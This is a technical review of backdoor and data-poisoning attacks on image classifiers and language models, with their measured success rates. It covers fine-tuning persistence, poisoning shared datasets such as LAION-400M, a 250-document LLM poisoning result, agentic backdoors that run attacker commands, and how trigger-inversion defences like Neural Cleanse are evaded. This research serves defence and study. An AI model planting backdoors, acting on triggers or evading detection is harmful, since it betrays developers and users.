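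The search in step 2 greatly raises the success rate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored model separately for each of three collections of object photographs, CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, the success rate for "sunflower" was 68.84 per cent on CIFAR-100, 10.94 per cent on Caltech 101 and 6.29 per cent on Caltech 256. With the optimised pattern and everything else unchanged, the rates were 100, 98.68 and 98.79 per cent.

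Across six tasks and three image network designs, the attack's success rate ranged from 91.47 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on clean inputs mostly stayed within one percentage point of a clean network's, but on pictures of pets it fell by about 3.5 points in two of the three designs.

TransTroj lets the attacker choose the target class again, but only if the downstream network has that class. "Sunflower" is a class in CIFAR-100 and both Caltech collections, so the same trigger makes all three networks predict "sunflower". When Wang and colleagues attacked five tasks with five target classes, each class had its own trigger, so an attacker would have to use the right one for each network.

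The success rates cover only networks that have the target class, so they don't measure what the sunflower trigger does in a network without sunflowers. A classifier of dog and cat breeds still has to output one of those breeds. If the triggered pictures stay close together in the representation, it will probably give most of them the same breed, as in the example with (1, 1), but the attacker won't have chosen which one.

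### Why fine-tuning on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place

The three attacks above date from 2021 to 2024, and all depend on what developers do with the pre-trained model after downloading it. Some developers train only the new layers on top, so F stays exactly as the attacker left it. Wang and colleagues tested this setup with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and TransTroj succeeded on every triggered picture in three datasets.

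Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it does not change them equally. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg explain that clean data do not activate the neurons that carry a backdoor, so training barely affects them. A neuron in a simple network shows why. Let z be its input, let its output be h = max(0, u · z), and let it add a · h to the score s of the target class. The gradients that training uses to adjust the weights a and u are

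∂ℓ/∂a = (∂ℓ/∂s) · h

∂ℓ/∂u = (∂ℓ/∂s) · a · z if h > 0, and 0 otherwise

If the neuron responds only to the trigger, h is zero on every clean example. Both gradients are then zero, so the weights don't change, however wrong the neuron's response to the trigger is. In real networks, such neurons are rarely inactive on all clean data, so their weights may still change a little.

Idle neurons can't be the whole explanation, though, because a backdoor can survive the removal of the neurons that clean data leave idle. Shen and colleagues tried this on their BERT model. Most triggers still worked after they removed 30 per cent of the neurons, by which point clean accuracy had fallen from 98.35 to 89.45 per cent. With TransTroj, the attack success rate was still 89.59 per cent after Wang and colleagues disabled half the channels in an image network.

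The trigger can also be a word that appears in the clean data. Shen and colleagues used common words as triggers and fine-tuned the model on 8,000 Amazon reviews. The word "the" occurred 40,124 times in these reviews, but 1.72 insertions were still enough, on average, to change the model's answer. The model had learned to respond to several repetitions, and the few in an ordinary sentence did not activate the backdoor. Words that mattered to the task lost more of their effect as triggers. "Great" needed 8.40 insertions and "bad" 14.8, compared with 2.13 for "can". Learning to tell good reviews from bad ones requires a network to change how it handles "great" more than how it handles "can".

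These results fit a more general description. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data and g_b the gradient of the loss on triggered data with the attacker's labels. One step of fine-tuning moves the weights by −η g_c, where η is a small number. To a first approximation, the backdoor's loss changes by

ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero and fine-tuning on clean data leaves the backdoor in place. If they point in opposite directions, fine-tuning weakens the backdoor, and if they point the same way, fine-tuning strengthens it.

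Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this on small language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They measured the alignment of the two gradients by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. An ordinary trigger of rare words had a cosine of 0.20, and fine-tuning the smallest model on clean film reviews reduced its success rate from 100 to 70 per cent. They then searched for a better-aligned trigger and found one with a cosine of 0.60, whose success rate stayed at 100 per cent.

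The formula alone doesn't explain the result for the ordinary trigger. A cosine of 0.20 is still positive, so the backdoor should have become slightly stronger. But the formula is an approximation that holds only for a small step, and fine-tuning takes many steps. The bound Cui and colleagues derive has another term that grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and this term can outweigh the effect of the alignment when the alignment is weak.

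*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced the loss on clean data but left the weights in the region where the backdoor worked, even with all the available clean samples. Moving the weights further from their starting point weakened the backdoor and did little harm to performance on clean data.

Fine-tuning may also leave a backdoor in place because it mostly changes other parts of the model. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements. The researchers planted a backdoor only in the image and language parts, with an object such as a blue mug as the trigger. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data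 for four groups of simulated tasks. The attack success rate, which here measures how far the trigger stops the robot from completing its task, was between 91.3 and 99.9 per cent. On a real robot arm it averaged 79.8 per cent.

### When the backdoor fades

A backdoor that was not designed to survive fine-tuning can lose most of its effect. In the same robot experiments, a BadNets-style backdoor had an average success rate of 7.8 per cent after clean fine-tuning. The success rate of Cui and colleagues' ordinary trigger fell from 87 to 4 per cent in LLaMA3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the trigger had worked only 46 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The user in these language-model experiments fine-tuned on clean examples of the same task the attacker had poisoned, which is a harder test for a backdoor than fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

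A backdoor can also partly survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes a language model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of the articles correctly, against 91.68 per cent for one without the backdoor, so a user could not tell from its accuracy that it had a backdoor.

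Fine-tuning on more data weakens the backdoor more than fine-tuning for longer on the same data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers held up until 128,000 reviews, when several had to be inserted more times to work, and at 512,000 the attack failed. Repeating a smaller dataset 25 times had much less effect. The triggers weakened at first and then levelled off, presumably because the network had already fitted the data and its weights were barely changing. Few developers have half a million labelled examples, and Shen and colleagues found that most datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository, had fewer than 100,000.

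When a user fine-tunes a model on data meant to preserve an old skill, that data can also preserve the backdoor. Cui and colleagues took a model backdoored with their aligned trigger and fine-tuned it on programming and mathematics. Without any film reviews in the new data, the attack's success rate fell to 67 per cent, but accuracy on film reviews also fell, to 80.83 per cent. When they mixed some clean reviews back in, accuracy recovered to 87.79 per cent and the attack's success rate to 100 per cent.

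More drastic changes remove more of the backdoor but also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues reset the last layers of an image network to random values before fine-tuning it on pictures of pets. TransTroj remained effective until they reset the last four convolutional layers, which lowered its success rate from 99.73 to 32.92 per cent and clean accuracy from 88.33 to 79.49 per cent.

Distillation goes further and discards all the old weights. The user trains a new network, the student, to copy the old one's answers on clean data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000-class image classifiers in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. The success rates of four ordinary backdoors fell from between 97.73 and 99.98 per cent in the original network to between 0.09 and 0.80 per cent in the student. The student starts without the backdoor and never sees a picture containing the trigger,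 so it doesn't learn to respond to it.

This protection fails if the clean data contain the trigger. Lee and colleagues built backdoors on patterns that already occur in ordinary pictures, such as a common arrangement of pixels in one corner. The old network therefore gives the attacker's answer on some clean pictures, and the student learns to copy it. These backdoors still worked more than 96 per cent of the time. But the success rate was zero when the user distilled the network with pictures from 50 classes that did not include the target class.

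## One poisoned dataset, many networks trained on it

Networks can acquire the same backdoor without sharing weights if their developers train them on the same poisoned data. For example, anyone can download LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. Users then download the pictures from those addresses, so someone who takes over an address can replace the picture that later users get. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of the dataset this way, or roughly 40,000 pictures, at about $60.

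### Why the backdoor does not depend on one network

Suppose several developers download the same collection of road-sign photographs. An attacker has added a sticker to some of the signs and labelled them "stop". Developer k chooses a network and trains its weights θ_k to minimise

L_k(θ_k) = Σ ℓ(x, y; θ_k) + Σ ℓ(T(x), t; θ_k)

This is the same loss as in the 2020 experiment, except that t has no subscript, because these developers all have the same labels.

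The formula holds for any network design, and the easiest way to reduce the second sum is always to output "stop" whenever the sticker is present. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which network a developer will use, as long as that network can detect the trigger. A developer who shrinks the photographs before training might erase a one-pixel trigger, but probably not a large sticker.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe a trigger as just another feature of the data, like a cat's ears. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet photo collection and kept the correct label, "cat". A network trained on these pictures was more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Some features have this effect without an attacker. In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to pictures of other things makes networks more likely to output "deer".

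Khaddaj and colleagues also define how strong a feature is. Let g(n) be a network's average output on images with the feature, after training on exactly n examples of it. The output here measures how strongly the network favours the training label. The strength of the feature is then

s(n) = g(n + 1) − g(n)

which is the effect of one more example. To estimate it for a backdoor, they put a red square on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to a single class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each half contained about 250 of the 500 poisoned images. A developer who uses only part of a shared dataset can thus still receive plenty of poisoned samples.

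### Transfer from one design to another

*Imperio* (Chow, Wei and Yu, 2024) tested whether poisoned data made with one network would work on a network of a different design. The attacker types an instruction such as "food chilling appliance", and a trigger generator turns it into a faint pattern. When the attacker adds this pattern to a picture of a school bus, the network outputs "refrigerator". Chow and colleagues had trained the generator together with a network called ResNet18. The two had adapted to each other, so another network might not respond to the same patterns.

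They used the finished generator to poison part of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained two new networks on it from scratch. These were another ResNet18 and a VGG16, which has a different structure. The table shows the attack success rates for "known" instructions, which were used to train the generator, and "new" ones, which are other descriptions of the same classes.

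| Share of images poisoned | ResNet18, known | VGG16, known | ResNet18, new | VGG16, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.76% | 92.84% | 75.42% | 69.28% |
| 10% | 98.77% | 98.36% | 79.78% | 76.73% |
| 20% | 99.53% | 99.10% | 81.68% | 79.44% |

With known instructions, the attacker lost about 3 percentage points from the change of design at 5 per cent poisoning and less than half a point at 20 per cent. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, so 5 per cent is 5,000 images. That is about 25 for each target class if the attacker spreads them evenly, but it is a large share of someone else's dataset to poison.

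Poisoned data does not always transfer this well. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, wanted networks to misclassify one particular picture, such as an otter that they should label as a dog. This is not a backdoor attack, because it has no trigger and the attacker never alters the picture of the otter. Instead, the attacker makes faint changes to training pictures of dogs and leaves their correct labels alone. The changes minimise

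1 − cos(g_otter, g_dogs)

where g_otter is the gradient of the loss for the otter with the label "dog", and g_dogs is the gradient for the altered dogs. If the two gradients point the same way, each training step on the dogs also moves the network towards calling the otter a dog.

The attacker needs a network to compute these gradients, and the changes work best on that network. Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to alter 1 per cent of CIFAR-10. The attack then worked in 45 per cent of trials on new ResNet-18 networks, 36 per cent on MobileNet-V2 and only 8 per cent on VGG11. When they computed the changes with four ResNet-18 networks, the attack worked in 55 per cent of trials on ResNet-18 but only 7 per cent on VGG11. With two networks of each design, it worked in 49 per cent of trials on ResNet-18, 38 per cent on MobileNet-V2 and 35 per cent on VGG11. The attacker can therefore make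 one dataset work on several designs, but has to guess which designs the victims will choose.

The labels probably explain much of the difference between the two results. Of these two attacks, only Imperio uses false labels, and Turner and colleagues' simple triggers mostly failed when the labels were correct. But the comparison is rough because the attacks have different aims and Chow and colleagues poisoned a share of the data at least five times as large.

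### How many documents a language model needs

An attacker could hardly poison 5 per cent of the web text used to train a large language model. If an attack requires a fixed share of the training text, it becomes harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, whatever the model's size. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study, with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich.

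Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models.

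Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A model that chose evenly among 50 tokens at each step would produce text with a perplexity of 50. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

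With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed in all of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the attack worked on the largest model with a share about 22 times smaller.

The effect differed somewhat between models. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that with 250 documents, the final increase was about 240 for the smallest model and more than 400 for the others. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460.

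Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even as the poisoned share varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

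Clean text may fail to dilute the poison for the same reason that fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place. Still, when Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

If the number of poisoned documents matters, a developer gains some protection by using only part of a poisoned corpus. A random two-fifths of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents will contain about 100 of them, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. Adding clean text to the full corpus would not reduce the number of poisoned documents.

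Souly and colleagues say their work does not show whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or how many documents it would take to implant a more complex behaviour. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

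Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

The models in the main experiment differed in size but shared the same general design, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether backdoors transfer between designs. *MetaBackdoor* provides some evidence, since its length triggers worked every time in both Qwen-3 and Phi-4, which come from different developers.

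### What later experiments found

Experiments from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model secretly call an outside program. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never reached a 90 per cent success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have been almost half of it. Reaching that rate became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

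The number of poisoned examples needed can also fall as models grow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users train while leaving the main model unchanged. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of the questions that the 2025 study left open. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the target was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the largest model produced this command in 50.9 per cent of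 attempts after all the clean training. When given 32 attempts at each request, it produced the command at least once for 92.7 per cent of requests, compared with 51.9 and 13.1 per cent for the two smaller models.

A backdoor planted in web text can therefore survive later training, but a small number of documents was much less effective for this behaviour. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poison with a different trigger, a string of rare characters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 study, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 per cent of requests. With 200 times more poison, it did so for 20 per cent. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single run. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share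 of the training text.

Developers who train on the same data may get backdoors of different strengths. Hu and colleagues trained each main model three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training. For the middle-sized model, the success rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. In the *SilentCall* runs, the outcome also depended largely on the seed when the number of poisoned examples was near the threshold.

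Theory gives a partial explanation of why so little poison can be enough. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a classifier with a single neuron:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

Let π be the poisoned share of one class and α the strength of the trigger. If the model can adjust only the linear part, w · x + c, the poisoned samples tilt w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. An input with the trigger moves a distance α in that direction, so the total push towards the target class is proportional to πα². If the model also learns to use the squared term, it can detect the trigger directly, and the push grows as πα⁴. For a given success rate, the attacker needs

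linear model: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

model that learns the feature: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many samples, the trigger must be ten times stronger for the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger for the model that can learn new features. The attacker had the same kind of advantage with networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when those networks could learn new features.

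The formula doesn't fully explain the 2025 result. It still predicts that a 22-fold fall in the poisoned share requires a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Their trigger may have been stronger than the smaller models needed, or the larger models may have learned more from each document, and a model with one neuron can't show which explanation is right.

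### Same labels, same target class

Each poisoned sample in a shared dataset normally has one label, so every network trained on it learns the same wrong answer. The networks then share both a trigger and a target class, so the backdoor is not multi-targeted. The target classes can differ only if developers use different labels or train for different tasks. This conclusion follows from the loss function, but neither Chow and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues tested it, since each study gave all its networks the same classes or the same behaviour to learn.

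Developers sometimes convert a dataset's labels to suit their own task. Let m_k be the rule that developer k uses for this. A network that learns the backdoor will then satisfy

f_k(T(x)) = m_k(t)

for most inputs. The table shows what this would mean for an American speed-limit sign with the sticker, if the poisoned samples have the label "stop".

| Developer's task | Correct answer | Output with the sticker |
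|---|---|---|
| Name the sign | "speed limit" | "stop" |
| Name its shape | "rectangle" | "octagon" |
| Decide whether it gives an order or a warning | "order" | "order" |

The outputs belong to different lists of classes, but all of them describe a stop sign. The attacker chooses t once, and each developer's conversion rule determines the corresponding class in that developer's list. In the last row, the backdoor is harmless for this sign because speed-limit signs and stop signs both give orders. A warning sign with the sticker would still be misclassified. Developers who discard the labels and relabel the photographs correctly themselves would teach their networks to ignore the sticker.

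An attacker has more freedom if each image in the dataset has several labels. For example, a collection of portraits might list each person's name and age. The attacker could add one trigger to some of the portraits and falsify their names and ages independently. A network trained to recognise people would then learn to associate the trigger with a false name, and one trained to estimate age would learn to associate it with a false age. This satisfies f_k(T(x)) = t_k with target classes the attacker chose, although the two networks perform different tasks.

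To make the networks give different answers to the same input, the attacker would have to give their developers different data under the same dataset name. A dataset like LAION-400M could in principle allow this, because each developer downloads the pictures separately from a list of web addresses with fixed captions. An attacker who controls several of these addresses could send a picture of a stickered sign to one developer from an address captioned "stop sign", and to another from an address captioned "left turn". The attacker would need to recognise each developer's downloads, and the developers could discover the difference by comparing their copies of the files.

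## Reconstructing the trigger from one network: Neural Cleanse

A customer who buys a finished network usually can't inspect the training data, but they can search the network for a trigger. In trigger inversion, the defender uses optimisation to look for a small pattern that makes the network give the same answer to almost every image, and treats such a pattern as a sign of a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse*, a widely used version from 2019, came from researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the University of Chicago and Virginia Tech. It requires the network's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but no image with the trigger.

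### Searching for the smallest trigger

The defender doesn't know the target class, so they try every class in turn. For each class c, they look for a sticker that makes the network output c. Two sets of numbers describe the sticker. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines where the sticker is and how opaque it is. The pattern p gives its colours. An image with the sticker is then

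T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. The defender chooses m and p to minimise

Σ ℓ(T(x), c; θ) + λ|m|

The first term is small when the network assigns the images with the sticker to class c. In the second term, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the sticker covers. The defender keeps the weights θ fixed and uses the gradient of the loss to improve the whole sticker a little at each step, just as ordinary training uses it to improve the weights.

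The constant λ balances the two terms. If it is too large, the best solution is no sticker, and if it is too small, the sticker can cover most of the image. Neural Cleanse adjusted λ during the search so that the sticker produced class c on more than 99 per cent of the clean images.

A sticker that makes a clean road-sign network classify every sign as a stop sign has to hide the features of many different signs, so it will probably be large. In a backdoored network, the attacker's trigger already has this effect. If that trigger covers 16 pixels and works on nearly every image, the smallest mask for the target class can't be much larger than 16 pixels, while the masks for other classes may need to cover 100. The search could miss this smallest mask and settle on a larger one.

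### Deciding which mask is too small

Mask sizes also differ between the classes of a clean network, so the defender needs a rule for deciding which differences matter. *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To calculate it, take the median of the mask sizes, find the distance of each size from that median, and take the median of those distances. If s_c is the mask size for class c, its anomaly index is

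a_c = |s_c − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The defender flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, because an unusually large mask only means that the class is hard to imitate.

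Suppose a network has ten classes with mask sizes of 95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 92, 100, 97, 103 and 18. The median is 99. The distances from it, in ascending order, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 11 and 81, so the MAD is 4 and the scaled deviation is 5.93. The last class has an index of 81/5.93, or 13.7, so the defender flags it. The next smallest mask, 92, has an index of 1.2.

The mean and standard deviation would separate these classes less clearly. The mean is 92 and the standard deviation is 25.1, which gives the last class a score of 2.9. Its small mask inflates the standard deviation it is measured against, so with ten classes the score could never exceed 3, however small the mask was.

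In the 2019 experiments, a threshold of 2 caused no false alarms in clean networks. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, it would flag about 2.3 per cent of clean classes by chance, or about 29 in a network with 1,283 classes. Very small masks therefore seem to be rarer in clean networks than a normal distribution would predict.

### The results in 2019

The researchers planted BadNets-style backdoors in four networks: a digit recogniser, a classifier of 43 German traffic signs, and two face recognisers, one for 65 people and one for 1,283. The trigger was a white square covering about 1 per cent of the image. They also tested two face recognisers, each with 2,622 classes, that another team had backdoored using the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to activate particular neurons strongly.

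All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method identified the correct target class every time. It also flagged 23 other classes in the network that recognises 1,283 people and one in a Trojan network.

The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5 per cent of images, but they were not exact copies of the originals. The table gives the sizes in pixels.

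| Network | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The search removes any pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. In the first four networks, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the white square. In the two Trojan networks, it was in a different place and looked different from the original trigger, so the defender found another way to activate the same backdoor.

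An imperfect copy of the trigger was enough to repair the networks. The researchers added the recovered trigger to a fifth of the images in a clean training set, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned each network for one pass through the set. The attacker's original trigger then worked at most 6.7 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned the four BadNets networks on clean images alone, the original trigger still worked more than 93 per cent of the time.

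The search took an average of 14.6 seconds per class for the recogniser with 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. The researchers reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and completing only the promising ones and a random sample for comparison.

The method becomes less reliable as the trigger grows. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it could no longer detect a white square larger than 14 by 14, because the mask for the target class was then about as large as the masks for the other classes. A person would probably notice a sticker covering a fifth of a sign, but might not notice a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which also requires a large mask.

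*GARD* (2026) describes a related problem with InverTune, a defence for models that match images with text. InverTune uses a small patch to identify the target class before it reconstructs the trigger. When the trigger was spread over the whole image and the target class was "banana", the attack succeeded 93.77 per cent of the time, but InverTune most often identified the target as "screen". When given the correct class, InverTune reduced the attack success rate to 3.45 per cent. The rest of the defence could therefore work against this trigger, but only if the defender already knew the target class.

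### Many target classes in one network

The outlier test depends on most classes being clean. Suppose six of a network's ten classes are target classes, and the mask sizes are 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 98, 100, 102 and 105. The median is now 19.5 and the MAD is again 4, so the scaled deviation is again 5.93. The smallest mask has an index of 4.5/5.93, or 0.76, and the test flags none of the six target classes. The four clean classes have indices above 13, but they aren't flagged either, because the test flags only masks smaller than the median.

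With four target classes, the test would still work. For mask sizes of 15, 16, 17, 18, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105 and 110, the smallest mask has an index of 5.0. The limit was lower in the 2019 experiments, where Neural Cleanse could detect backdoors with up to three target classes out of ten in the digit network, and up to about eight out of 43 in the traffic-sign network. Mask sizes for clean classes probably vary more in real networks than in these examples, which makes small masks stand out less.

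The search itself still worked in the traffic-sign network, where every target class had a smaller mask than every clean class and the recovered triggers looked like the originals. A person who saw the mask sizes in the example would notice two groups that the anomaly index does not reveal. The defender can also repair every class without deciding which ones are suspicious. Doing this when all 43 traffic-sign classes had backdoors reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83 per cent.

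Neural Cleanse also has difficulty when several triggers share a target class, because one search finds only one of them. The researchers planted nine white squares in different positions as triggers for one target class, and needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring every trigger's success rate below 5 per cent. Reese and colleagues also list this as a weakness of trigger inversion, though the method worked in more than half of the TrojAI programme's rounds of testing.

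### One trigger whose target depends on the true class

In an all-to-X attack, one trigger produces X target classes, depending on the true class of the image. This undermines the search as well as the outlier test. The defender searches for a sticker that turns every sign into "stop", but the attacker's sticker does that only for some signs, so the mask has to be larger to change the rest.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested *Neural Cleanse* against this attack on CIFAR-10 in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. They poisoned 5 per cent of the training images and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows the average attack success rates.

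| Target classes | Before the defence | After *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 86.4% |

Two target classes were enough to defeat the defence, although most of the ten classes were still clean. The extended version of the paper (2025) confirms that the mask sizes had no clear outlier with more than one target class, so *Neural Cleanse* classified the networks as clean.

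But using more target classes lowers the attack's success rate, especially when the attacker can poison only a few images. With 0.2 per cent of the images poisoned, the attack worked 87.8 per cent of the time with one target class but only 43.8 per cent with ten. Wang and colleagues also tested five other defences, some of which worked in particular cases, but none worked in every case. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, reduced the attack success rate to 5.8 per cent with ten target classes but only to 79.3 per cent with two.

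Some attacks with several target classes are easier to stop. In a One-to-N attack, each target class has its own trigger, so the network contains several ordinary backdoors. The extended version tests both attacks against a defence called IBD, which looks for inputs whose classification stays the same when the defender amplifies some of the network's internal values. IBD reduced the success rate of One-to-N to below 40 per cent for two, five, eight and ten target classes, but did so for the all-to-X attack only with two.

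### Marksman and M-to-N

*Marksman Backdoor*, in which a generator makes triggers for any class the attacker requests, also evaded the outlier test. The anomaly index stayed below 2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and TinyImageNet. This may be because every class is a possible target, which leaves no clean majority to compare with. It may also be because the triggers are faint, differ from image to image and cover the whole picture, while the search favours a small patch that works on every image. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

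The attack in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* blends its triggers almost invisibly into the image, and the average anomaly index again stayed below 2. The researchers attribute this partly to the pixel changes being different for each image.

Both attacks also evaded STRIP, a defence that checks inputs while the network is in use. STRIP mixes each input with clean images and flags it if the network's prediction hardly changes, since a trigger often still works in the mixture. With Marksman, the predictions varied about as much for triggered images as for clean ones. Fine-Pruning didn't work against Marksman either, because it reduced clean accuracy more than it reduced the attack success rate.

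One defence, Neural Attention Distillation, did remove most of the M-to-N backdoor, but it also made the network much less accurate on clean inputs. It fine-tunes a suspect network with guidance from a second network. On CIFAR-10, with five target classes, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.72 to 10.88 per cent and clean accuracy from 93.32 to 40.78 per cent. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell to 11.35 per cent, which is exactly the share of 1s in the standard test set, so the network probably classified every image as a 1.

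These results are stronger evidence about the outlier test than about the other defences. The test's failure follows from how it works, as the example with six target classes shows. A repair method that leaves a network barely able to recognise anything may have had poor settings, and the researchers who ran it had also designed the attack.

### Judging each trigger by how well it works

A defender can avoid the outlier test by measuring how well each recovered trigger works. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a customer who can run a network but cannot see its weights. The customer specifies a kind of trigger, such as a patch or a warp, and searches for the version that most often produces a given class.

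Without the weights, the customer can't calculate gradients. Popovic and colleagues instead change the trigger at random and run the network again. They keep changes that improve the trigger. Early in the search, they also keep some that make it worse, which helps them avoid settling on a mediocre pattern.

Simply counting the images that change class would give this search little guidance, because a slightly better trigger may not change any answers. They therefore use a smoother score. For each triggered image, let δ be the probability the network gives to class c minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. The score is the average of

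1 / (1 + e^(−κδ))

over the images, where κ is a positive constant. This rises gradually as class c becomes more probable. A high score for any class is evidence of a backdoor, whatever the scores of the others, so the customer doesn't need a clean majority.

The table shows the share of backdoored networks that *DeBackdoor* and *Neural Cleanse* detected when the trigger was a patch. False alarm rates were at most 5 per cent. In the first two columns of results, the trigger makes the network classify images of every class as one target class. In the last two, it affects only images from one true class.

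| Dataset | Every class: *Neural Cleanse* | Every class: *DeBackdoor* | One class: *Neural Cleanse* | One class: *DeBackdoor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 7% | 88% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| ImageNet-R | 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the figures for the older methods come from an earlier study, so the comparison is not fully independent, but the largest differences are still hard to dismiss.

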